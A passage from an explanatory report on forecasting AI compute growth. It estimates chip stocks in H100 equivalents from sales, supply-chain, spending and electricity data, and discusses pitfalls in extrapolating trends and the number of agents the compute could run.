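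Forecasting the parts separately removes one error but introduces another, because the small part is usually the one that people have measured worst. If AI's share in 2024 was 10% instead of 15%, the same calculation gives about 830 TWh in 2030, and if it was 20%, about 960 TWh. Separating the parts is still worth doing when they grow at very different rates and the forecast covers many years, but for next year's total the simple trend is likely to be just as good.

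### A question that changed

Sometimes the starting number and the latest number measure different things. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses about AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements would now count. The share of firms answering yes went from roughly 10% to roughly 18%.

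Very little of that rise can be new adoption, because the old and new questions were asked only weeks apart. A forecaster who treated the difference between a figure from autumn 2025 and one from that winter as a year's growth would get a growth factor of 1.8 and project that 58% of firms would use AI two years later.

The usual fix is to multiply all the earlier figures by 1.8, so an old reading of 5% becomes 9%. This gives the right growth rate if the ratio between answers to the two questions was always the same, which nobody can verify. Firms may have started using AI in marketing or accounting before they used it in production. If so, the ratio was higher in earlier years and the adjusted series shows too much growth. Measuring growth only between answers to the same question is safer, though it leaves a shorter record.

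### Checks

Each of these distortions leaves a trace that a forecaster can look for before extending a growth rate.

| Possible distortion | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny base | Find the counts at both dates | Repeating the multiple would exceed everyone who could be counted |
| Surge year | Recalculate the growth factor, leaving out one year at a time | One year changes the result far more than the others |
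| Late record | Compare the growth of the stock with that of additions, using only suppliers present throughout | The stock grows faster, or the total jumps when a supplier enters |
| Steady additions | Plot the additions themselves on an ordinary axis | Additions are flat while the percentage falls |
| Mixed parts | Project the parts separately and add them | The sum pulls away from the extended total |
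| Changed definition | Read the definition or question used at each date | The series jumps between two consecutive readings |

When a stock grows faster than its additions, the record may have started too late, but this isn't proof. The chip stock grew faster than additions in 2025, and the estimate of missing chips showed that the record's late start explained little of the difference.

A forecaster can quickly check the Nvidia figures for a surge year by leaving out each year in turn and recalculating the average. Growth averages 3.2 times a year over all three years. The average rises to 3.6 without the year to the third quarter of 2024 and to 3.4 without the latest year, but falls to 2.6 without the year to the third quarter of 2023. Three observations are too few to establish the right growth rate for 2028, but a forecaster has to explain the 2023 surge before using the average.

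## How much AI compute exists, and in what unit should it be counted?

The Nvidia sales figures are estimates, because chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell. Sales are still a better starting point than a count of known computing clusters, because even a chip in a secret data center adds to some company's revenue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset of clusters covers only 10–20% of existing capacity.

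### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in four steps:

1. Take the "Compute" revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, and assume that 95–99% of it comes from hardware.
2. Divide this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips.
4. Multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

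Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI also reassigns the chips to calendar quarters, assuming a constant rate of sales within each financial quarter.

Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is a good example. The B300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which replaced Hopper (the H100 and H200). The B300 made up perhaps half of Blackwell sales in the financial quarter that ended in July and two thirds in the next. Most buyers get these chips in racks of 72. HSBC estimated that a rack sold for $3 million, or about $42,000 per chip, while Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million per rack. Part of the rack price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI's evidence points to a price between $38,000 and $49,000 per chip.

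The B300 row in Epoch AI's January 2026 table uses a price of $43,000 and corresponds to revenue of about $23.3 billion. Dividing the revenue by the price gives 541,067 chips (90% interval: 460,762 to 637,915). Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these chips add 1.37 million H100e (1.16 to 1.61 million), about 35% of all the capacity in the table for that quarter. The two intervals are equally wide in percentage terms because Epoch AI treats the factor of 2.53 as exact. They therefore allow for errors in the number of chips, but not for chips running slower in practice than their specifications suggest.

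The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper chips, excluding its special models for China. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, and at $30,000 it would be 4.2 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company sold 4 million of these chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's figures are right, the model's total is too low by about 0.9 million H100e, roughly 5% of everything sold by then. Errors like this don't cancel out when Epoch AI adds up the quarters, because the same price assumptions affect many quarters.

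Epoch AI uses a similar method for AMD. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, and works out a price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Its Amazon estimate relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed for its Trainium2 chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts.

### The total so far

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e. It came out on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. In May, Epoch AI put the total at roughly 20 million. Both figures cover only chips sold by the end of 2025, so the increase doesn't reflect purchases made between January and May. The January data for Nvidia stopped in late October and so missed most of the last quarter of 2025.

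| Chips sold by | Million H100e | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 12.6 | Sum of the rows in the January 2026 table |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | Sum of the rows in the January 2026 table |
| December 2025 | about 20 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| June 2026 | 31 to 33 | Calculated from growth of 2.6 times in a year |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the 8-bit capacity of all chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Multiplying Epoch AI's rounded mid-2025 stock of 12 million by 2.6 gives the lower figure of 31 million. Adding two quarters of sales to the 20 million at the end of 2025 also gives 31 million, if sales began at 4 million a quarter and grew at the revised rate of 2.5 times a year. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both calculations rest on the same sales data.

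### Sold chips and running chips

Chips have to be installed before they can run, so Epoch AI estimates running capacity from earlier sales. For the end of 2025, it estimates 16 million H100e if the delay is one quarter (the amount sold by September) and 12 million if the delay is two quarters (the amount sold by June).

For a stock that grows by a factor of r each year, with a delay of L years, the relationship is

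running stock = sold stock × r^(−L)

When cumulative sales triple each year and chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 76% of the compute sold to date is running. Cumulative sales to mid-2026 grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 a year, so with the same delay 79% would be running, or about 25 million H100e.

If the delay L and the growth factor stay the same, the running stock grows as fast as the sold stock and reaches each threshold L years later. While the delay is shrinking, the running stock grows faster than the sold stock. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". Suppose the whole industry had cut its delay from three months to one over a year in which the sold stock tripled. The running stock would have grown 3.6-fold, and a forecaster who extended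 that rate would have treated a one-time boost to growth as permanent. One company's experience is weak evidence about the industry, though, and the true delay may be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any data center has received them.

Counting running chips instead of sold chips also changes estimates of market share. OpenAI's capacity was 8.5% of all capacity sold by the end of 2025, but it was 11% of running capacity if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, and 14% if they start two quarters after. Running capacity is the fairer comparison because OpenAI was already using its chips.

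### How long chips last

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. While sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, including retired chips in the total makes little difference, because 84% of the chips are less than two years old. If sales have always grown by a factor of r a year, the share of chips more than L years old is r^(−L).

| Annual growth factor of sales | Share older than 3 years | Share older than 6 years |
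|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 33% |

The real share of old chips is smaller than the first row suggests, because sales surged in 2023. In the January table, the chips sold from the start of 2022 to June 2023 add up to 0.64 million H100e. Scrapping all of them would have lowered the mid-2026 total by about 2%.

Chip lifespans would matter much more if growth stopped. If sales levelled off at 25 million H100e a year, the stock would grow until retirements matched sales. That would happen at 75 million H100e if chips lasted three years and at 150 million if they lasted six. A forecaster can ignore retirement for 2027, but a forecast for the 2030s that includes a slowdown needs an explicit lifespan.

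### Three ways to measure the same chips

The H100e measures arithmetic. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference, and the major developers also use them for training. Counting operations on longer or shorter numbers would usually give similar ratios between chips. But the H100e doesn't capture other differences between chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has 76% more memory than an H100, and a B300 counts the same as the cheaper B200.

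Memory matters because a language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text from memory. The processors often spend much of this time waiting for data. *Memory bandwidth*, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

Epoch AI estimates the world's total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips of each model shipped by that model's bandwidth. This requires more information than the H100e total does, because Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together. Epoch AI used evidence such as press reports and export rules to estimate that the H200's share of the two chips' shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The resulting total is between 68 and 75 million TB/s, and it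 has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2022.

The bandwidth trend of 4.1 times a year and the 2.6 times growth in 8-bit capacity cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. The recorded stock of 8-bit capacity rose from 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 20 million at the end of 2025, which is also 4.1 times a year. If the bandwidth trend describes cumulative shipments, as the capacity total does, bandwidth and arithmetic have grown at about the same pace. Both long-run rates include the 2023 surge, so neither is a good guide to next year.

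Epoch AI's third measure, the *Inference Performance Index*, estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI bases the estimate on an agent that has already stored 262,000 tokens of earlier work and adds about 1,000 new ones with each request. This is roughly the position of a programming agent that has read many files and is about to make its next change. To serve the request, the chip has to hold the stored text, read it quickly, do the arithmetic and exchange data with other chips.

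By this measure, a GB300, the usual form of the B300, can do eight times as much as an H200, but it can do less than three times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of its agent capacity. As they replaced older chips, agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). Epoch AI compared the same chips over the same year, so the difference in growth rates comes from the unit.

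| Unit | Growth factor | Period | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations (H100e) | 2.6 | Year to mid-2026 | How much arithmetic is available for training models? |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 a year | Since 2022 | How fast could models generate text? |
| Inference Performance Index | 4.6 | Year to mid-2026 | How many agents' requests could the chips serve at once? |

The right row for measuring the growth of AI compute depends on what the compute is for. A company planning a training run cares mostly about arithmetic, and would overestimate its options if it used the index. Someone who wants to know how many agents the stock could run would underestimate the number if they used H100e. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns of a shortage that would be worst for agents working with long texts, so the choice of unit could determine whether capacity looks adequate.

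The index is also the least tested of the three units. It leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated speed. The growth factor of 4.6 is still right if every chip falls short by half. But if older chips, with more mature software, reach 75% of their calculated speed, the GB300's advantage over the H200 is 5.3-fold instead of eightfold, and the growth factor is too high.

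Epoch AI expects the stock to grow more slowly in future, even if it did grow 4.6 times last year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. That is less than 4.6, so the stock's growth should slow. The next generation of Nvidia chips is also a smaller improvement, at about 2.2 times the GB300.

Companies often state their capacity in gigawatts instead, which must be converted to H100e. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e. One gigawatt corresponded to about 500,000 H100e in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025, because newer chips did more computation per watt. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year in gigawatts and quadrupled in H100e. A forecaster who projects gigawatts and converts them at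 today's ratio will underestimate the future stock of compute.

### What the totals leave out

Epoch AI tracks the largest chip designers, and has added the Chinese company Cambricon since its January release. It leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, as well as Nvidia's gaming chips, which some people use for AI. It also counts sales of the L40, a less powerful Nvidia data center chip, as zero. These omissions make the total slightly too low.

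Huawei's numbers are much less certain than Nvidia's. The January table lists the same 50,000 Ascend 910B and 150,000 Ascend 910C chips in every quarter of 2025, so it can't show whether Huawei's sales rose or fell during the year. Epoch AI advises readers not to take the intervals for these chips "too literally". In the third quarter, Huawei's chips came to about 132,000 H100e, or 3.4% of the world total. Doubling that figure would hardly change the world total, but it would greatly change an estimate of China's own chip production.

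Amazon's share is larger, at about 10% in the same quarter of the January table, but Epoch AI has since cut its Trainium2 estimate. The table also lists 250,000 of Amazon's older chips in each quarter of 2024. Epoch AI labels this figure "more speculative" and gives no interval for it, but these chips add only 48,000 H100e a quarter.

Idle chips are a bigger problem for estimating how much work AI systems do. Epoch AI notes that some chips may never go into service, and its totals count a chip at full capacity even if its owner uses it for an hour a day. If owners kept their chips busy 40% of the time one year and 60% the next, while the stock of chips in service grew 2.5-fold, the work done would grow 3.75-fold. The part of that growth that came from busier chips could not continue for long, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

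## How is the compute stock projected, and what could end the trend?

The simplest projection of the compute stock extends the trend fitted to past quarterly sales and adds each year's sales to the total. It starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, including 4 million in that year's last quarter, and assumes sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Buyers would then add 29 million H100e in 2026, 73 million in 2027 and 183 million in 2028. The stock would reach 49 million by the end of 2026, 306 million by the end of 2028 and 1.9 billion by the end of 2030.

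This is a reasonable guide to the next year or so, but the calculation includes nothing that could slow growth. To judge whether 1.9 billion is possible, a forecaster has to work out what factories, money and electricity it would take.

### Splitting growth into factors

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, April 2025) multiplies two growth factors. Chip efficiency, the arithmetic that a given area of silicon can do, grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Chip production, the total area of silicon in the AI chips made each year, grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. Their product is 2.23, which the forecast rounds to 2.25. At that rate, its base of 10 million H100e in March 2025 grows to about 100 million by December 2027.

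Dean extrapolates the efficiency factor from a historical trend and checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip to do six times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That would be 2.5 times as much arithmetic per unit area after three years, or growth of about 1.35 times a year.

Dean based the production factor on the two manufacturing steps he expected to limit output. One is *advanced packaging*, which joins processors and memory closely enough to exchange data quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, does most of this work. The other is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made by stacking memory chips. Suppliers of both expected growth of about 1.6 times a year. Dean thought they would double their capacity each year instead, but he divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make,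 which gives a factor of about 1.65.

Splitting growth into production and efficiency lets a forecaster change one factor and leave the other alone, which the fitted line does not allow. AI 2027 forecasts that production growth will fall from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after 2027, when silicon wafers for AI chips start to run short. If efficiency keeps improving at 1.35 times a year, annual output then grows 1.7 times a year instead of 2.2. Starting from AI 2027's figures for 2027, a stock of 100 million H100e and output of 60 million, the stock reaches about 660 million by the end of 2030, compared with 1.2 billion without the slowdown.

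AI 2027 measures efficiency per unit area, which avoids counting the larger size of new chips twice. Multiplying the growth in performance *per chip* (sixfold in three years, or 1.82 times a year) by the growth in silicon area would double-count it, giving growth of 3.0 times a year and a total that is too high by a factor of 2.4 after three years.

A less obvious problem is that the two factors may not move independently. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the uncertainty in the total growth rate g = a × b is

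Var(ln g) = Var(ln a) + Var(ln b) + 2 Cov(ln a, ln b)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two factors could be 15% too high in all three years or 15% too low in all three. If the two factors' errors are independent of each other, the three-year multiple is typically off by a factor of 1.8. If both errors are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2.3, and if they are in opposite directions, the errors cancel.

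There are reasons to expect both kinds of correlation. A boom in AI spending pays for both new chip designs and new factories, so both factors could easily be too low, or too high if the boom ends. But more advanced chips are also harder to package, so faster progress in efficiency can reduce the number of chips that factories produce. AI 2027's division by 1.2 accounts for the second effect but not the first, which seems more important in a forecast that depends on continued enthusiasm for AI.

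Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on Dean's work but assumes growth will slow gradually. Its compute forecast starts from about 30 GW of AI data center capacity at the beginning of 2026 and reaches about 370 GW by 2031, as growth falls from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031. The scenario's text doesn't list a growth factor for each year, but a steady decline between those two rates reproduces the total almost exactly. Factors of 2.2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.25 multiply to about 12.5, which turns 30 GW into about 376 GW. Constant growth of 2.2 times a year would give more than 1,500 GW, which exceeds the capacity of all the power stations in the United States.

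The forecast is sensitive to its starting growth rate. Epoch AI's figures imply that the power drawn by newly sold chips grows by a factor of 1.8 a year. If the forecast starts at that rate and falls to the same 1.25, the total for 2031 is only about 230 GW.

Europe 2031 also measures compute in gigawatts, so its total isn't directly comparable with AI 2027's. A 12-fold rise in power turns 20 million H100e into about 790 million if the world's chips become 26% more energy-efficient each year, the rate AI 2027 uses, or 1.3 billion at Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 40%. Measuring in gigawatts also overstates the share of countries with inefficient chips. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but around 5% in H100e.

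### Building up from factory output

A third approach is to estimate factories' capacity to make the parts that every leading AI chip needs. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of these parts Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. It multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the silicon, packaging and memory in each chip, allowed for faulty parts and unsold stock, and divided by total supply. It also shifted the dates, because factories make a chip's processors about 16 weeks before it ships and package the chip about eight weeks before.

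The four companies used over 90% of the supply of both HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's main form of advanced packaging. But they used only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which TSMC and others cut processors. Phones and other computers use the same kind of wafer.

AI chip designers can get more packaging and memory by waiting for suppliers to expand or by taking supply from other buyers, but there is little supply left to take from other buyers. If AI chip designers already use 90% of the supply, taking the rest would give them a one-time increase in output of 11%. After that, the number of chips can grow only as fast as packaging and memory capacity.

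Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints imply that average packaging capacity was 2.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Multiplying by AI 2027's efficiency factor of 1.35 implies that new computing power grew 2.8 times, close to Epoch AI's estimate that installations grew 2.7 times that year. A match in one year could be luck, but it is consistent with packaging capacity having determined how fast installations grew.

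The same calculation puts the stock at about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, almost the same as the fitted line gives. It assumes that TSMC expands its packaging capacity 1.6-fold during the year, as it had announced by early 2025. Average capacity would then rise 1.7-fold and new computing power 2.3-fold.

Logic wafers allow much more growth at first, because AI chip designers could use eight times as many before taking the whole supply. If their use grows by a factor of 1.65 a year while wafer capacity grows by 15% a year, as AI 2027 estimates, their share rises from 12% in 2025 to about 50% in 2029. Well before they used every wafer, they would be competing with phone makers for them, which would raise prices.

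Europe 2031 bases its upper limit on the number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, it assumes that the world will have about 700 of them by 2031. If those machines made only AI chips, they could supply 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The scenario's forecast requires adding about 340 GW, around 40% of that maximum. This is physically possible, but AI's average share of the output would have to be more than three times the 12% that Epoch AI found for advanced wafers in 2025.

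The supply method has weaknesses too. Epoch AI measures HBM supply by market value, which was $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. This counts what manufacturers sold, so a 90% share shows who bought the memory but not whether the factories were full. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* gives other evidence of a shortage, noting that all three parts have been in tight supply since 2023. It also warns that the share not assigned to the four companies may be unused capacity, other buyers' purchases or an error in the model. The unassigned share of HBM jumped to about 38% at the end of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect.

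A shortage encourages suppliers to build more factories. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly quintupled in the two years when it was thought to be the bottleneck. Supply data are therefore most useful for the years covered by existing construction plans. A forecast for 2030 also requires guessing about factories that companies haven't yet decided to build.

### Working back from money

The trend also depends on someone paying for the chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle buy most of the infrastructure, and are called *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centers. Their *capital expenditure*, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Their *operating cash flow* is the cash their business generates before capex is subtracted.

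Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' combined capex and operating cash flow from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different quarter moves that date only between the second and fourth quarters, because the growth rates are so far apart. The date varies much more by company, since Oracle's capex had already overtaken its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's would do so in about the third quarter of 2028.

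Capital spending is straining Amazon's finances. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over a year, even though operating cash flow rose by 30%.

A company that crosses this line can keep spending by drawing on its savings, borrowing or selling shares. FactSet (2026) found that the hyperscalers were increasingly turning to debt, new shares and large leases. But capex growth then depends on how much investors are willing to lend, which could change faster than a company's income.

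Anthropic's case suggests that investors are willing to finance compute that costs several times a developer's annual revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centers. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute.

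The loans are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google made a similar promise for the data centers. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without such support, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. The deals therefore depend on the suppliers staying financially healthy. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, those suppliers would lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time.

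The compute forecast multiplies growth in spending by growth in computing power per dollar. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscaler capex at $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. The consensus forecast for 2027 to 2030 is roughly flat at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year. The table starts from the 13.3 million H100e added in 2025, on the assumption that purchases follow hyperscaler capex. It shows two Epoch AI rates of improvement in performance per dollar, about 30% a year over the long run and 49% since 2023.

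| End of year | Capex that year, $ billion | Stock if performance per dollar rises 30% a year, million H100e | Stock if it rises 49% a year | Stock from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 777 | 52 | 57 | 49 |
| 2027 | 1,100 | 112 | 135 | 123 |
| 2028 | 1,200 | 196 | 262 | 306 |
| 2029 | 1,100 | 296 | 435 | 764 |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 439 | 717 | 1,909 |

The fitted line and the spending forecast roughly agree up to the end of 2027. By 2030 the line is 2.7 to 4.3 times higher than the forecast. Even with flat spending, the stock would still be growing by about 50% to 65% a year then, because each year's money would buy better chips.

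Analysts' forecasts are too unstable to be a reliable basis for calculating spending through 2030. The consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose by about half during the year, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web, citing figures that Reuters compiled. Extending 70% growth is also questionable, because spending would take up a much larger share of the world economy. Epoch AI estimated that AI capex would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of 70% growth would raise this to about 8%, if the world economy stayed the same size.

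Money seems to limit Europe 2031's forecast more than EUV machines do. Anthropic's loans imply costs of up to $35 billion per gigawatt for chips and about $11 billion for buildings. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the full cost at as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. At $45 billion per gigawatt, adding 340 GW would cost about $15 trillion over five years. Analysts' consensus for hyperscaler capex over the same years totals $5.4 trillion. Other buyers would pay for part of the difference, but some hyperscaler spending has nothing to do with AI. Unless costs fall sharply, the forecast needs far more investment than analysts expect. The Information also cites a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, less than half of Europe 2031's figure for about the same time.

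### Working back from electricity and building sites

AI 2027 checks its forecast against the electricity supply. It projects that AI data centers will need 62 GW in 2027, up from 29 GW in 2026. About 50 GW of this would be in the United States, or roughly 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Because that share is modest, difficulty getting enough power to particular sites on time is more likely to stop growth than a shortage of national capacity.

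Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months (2.3 times a year), and the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3 times a year). The ratio of these rates implies that computing power per watt improved by about 43% a year, in line with the 40% that Epoch AI estimates for leading chips.

Developers can take an AI data center from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellite images and permits reveal many projects before they open, so forecasters can compare the trend with construction. In Epoch AI's list from June 2026, the largest site planned for the start of 2028 was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. Extending the seven-month doubling time to that date gives about 5.2 million. The list contained no new record between July 2026 and October 2027, a period in which the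 trend implies two doublings.

This could be an early sign of a slowdown, or developers may not have announced their largest sites yet. Lists of planned projects can overstate or understate future capacity. Europe 2031, which forecasts Europe's capacity site by site and expects it to rise from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031, points out that companies may never build some announced data centers, while others remain secret. A smaller record site also doesn't have to mean less total compute, because companies can spread the same chips over more locations.

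### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Physical quantities can't grow exponentially forever, so some forecasters fit an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The most common is the *logistic curve*:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, g is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. At any moment the quantity grows at the rate

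g × (1 − N/K)

When N is 1% of the ceiling K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. A forecaster would have to measure the growth rate more accurately than that to detect the ceiling. In the early years, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(g(t − t₀)), and doubling K has the same effect as moving t₀ earlier. Many pairs of K and t₀ therefore fit the data equally well.

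The invented curves below all pass through 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, when each is growing at a rate equivalent to 2.5 times a year.

| Ceiling, million H100e | End of 2022 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.04 | 92 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 117 | 686 |
| 10,000 | 1.28 | 124 | 1,649 |
| None | 1.28 | 125 | 1,953 |

Projections with ceilings of one billion and ten billion differ by a factor of ten in 2030 but by only about 20% in 2022, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of chip sales. Even a forecaster with perfect data for 2022 to 2025 could hardly tell which ceiling was right.

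Real data can also suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist. When chip sales slowed after the 2023 surge, their continuous growth rate fell by about half, from 1.79 to 0.92. On a logistic curve, this would put sales about halfway to their maximum. An automatic fit can't distinguish the end of a one-off surge from an approaching limit, so it could easily produce a precise but badly wrong ceiling.

Evidence about the ceiling has to come from somewhere else. Europe 2031 bases its projected slowdown on the expected number of EUV machines. The resulting path looks like the upper part of an S-curve, but it depends on assumptions about each machine's output and the share of that output that goes to AI. If manufacturers find a way to make more chips with each machine, the ceiling rises.

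### Growth that comes from a rising share

Much of the compute growth that forecasters expect at individual companies comes from a rising share of the world's stock. AI 2027 projects that the leading AI company's compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027, with 2.25 coming from growth in the world's stock and 1.5 from the company's rising share. Elsewhere the forecast gives 1.4 for the share, which would lower the total to 3.15. In the forecast, the company's share rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027, which implies a factor between 1.44 and 1.59 a year.

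The world's compute stock can keep growing for as long as factories can supply the chips and investors will pay for them, but a company with a 20% share can increase that share at most fivefold, which would take four years at 1.5 times a year. Any share it gains must also come from others. AI 2027 projects that the share used by smaller American companies will fall from 23% to 11%, and the share used by the rest of the world from 18% to 11%.

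Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, three of the most advanced developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, were already using 20–30% of the world's running AI compute between them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that these numbers are uncertain because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and researchers often have to infer their capacity from electricity use or spending.

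OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. If all three developers grew at that rate from a share of 25%, and the world's stock grew 2.7 times a year, they would use the entire stock after

ln(1 / 0.25) / ln(4 / 2.7) = 3.5 years

The figure of 2.7 is the growth of new installations in 2025. The stock itself tripled that year, but its growth should move towards that of new installations, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.5 times a year for the period since 2024. The table shows how many years it would take the three developers to reach 100%.

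| Share at the end of 2025 | World stock grows 2.5 times a year | 2.7 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The developers' growth has to slow before any of these dates, because everyone else would feel the squeeze much earlier. If the developers have a share s and grow fourfold while the total grows 2.7-fold, the capacity left for all other users changes by a factor of

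(2.7 − 4s) / (1 − s)

Other users' capacity still grows 2.3-fold a year at a share of 25%, but only 1.4-fold at 50%. Once the share passes 57%, other users have to give up chips they already use. Starting from 25%, this happens after about two years, around the beginning of 2028. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for recommendations and advertising, so they would have little reason to give up those chips.

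Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if total production does too. With performance per dollar improving by 30% to 49% a year, spending would have to grow about threefold each year. It would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, Epoch AI's starting point, to roughly $3 trillion in 2028 and between $7 trillion and $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

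## How many agents could the available compute run?

Dividing the computing capacity available for inference by what one agent needs gives the largest possible number of *concurrent agents*, meaning agents that run at the same moment:

agents = C × u / c

C is the combined peak speed of the chips used for inference, in operations per second. The utilisation, u, is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. One agent needs c operations per second, which is the number of tokens it processes each second times the operations per token. A language model does about two operations per token for each *active parameter*, a number inside the model that is used to process that token.

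Suppose a company runs 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The company's model has 100 billion active parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token, so an agent processing 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations a second. The company can then run 20,000 agents, or 20 per chip. These numbers are invented, but the real estimates all follow the same steps.

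### Why agents needn't grow as fast as compute

The same relationship holds between growth factors:

growth in agents = growth in compute × growth in efficiency / growth in tokens per agent

Efficiency here means the number of tokens the chips process per unit of peak compute. It rises when engineers improve utilisation or when a model needs fewer operations per token, and it falls when users move to a larger model. In all the invented cases below, compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

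| Case | Growth in efficiency | Growth in tokens per agent | Growth in agents | Multiple after three years |
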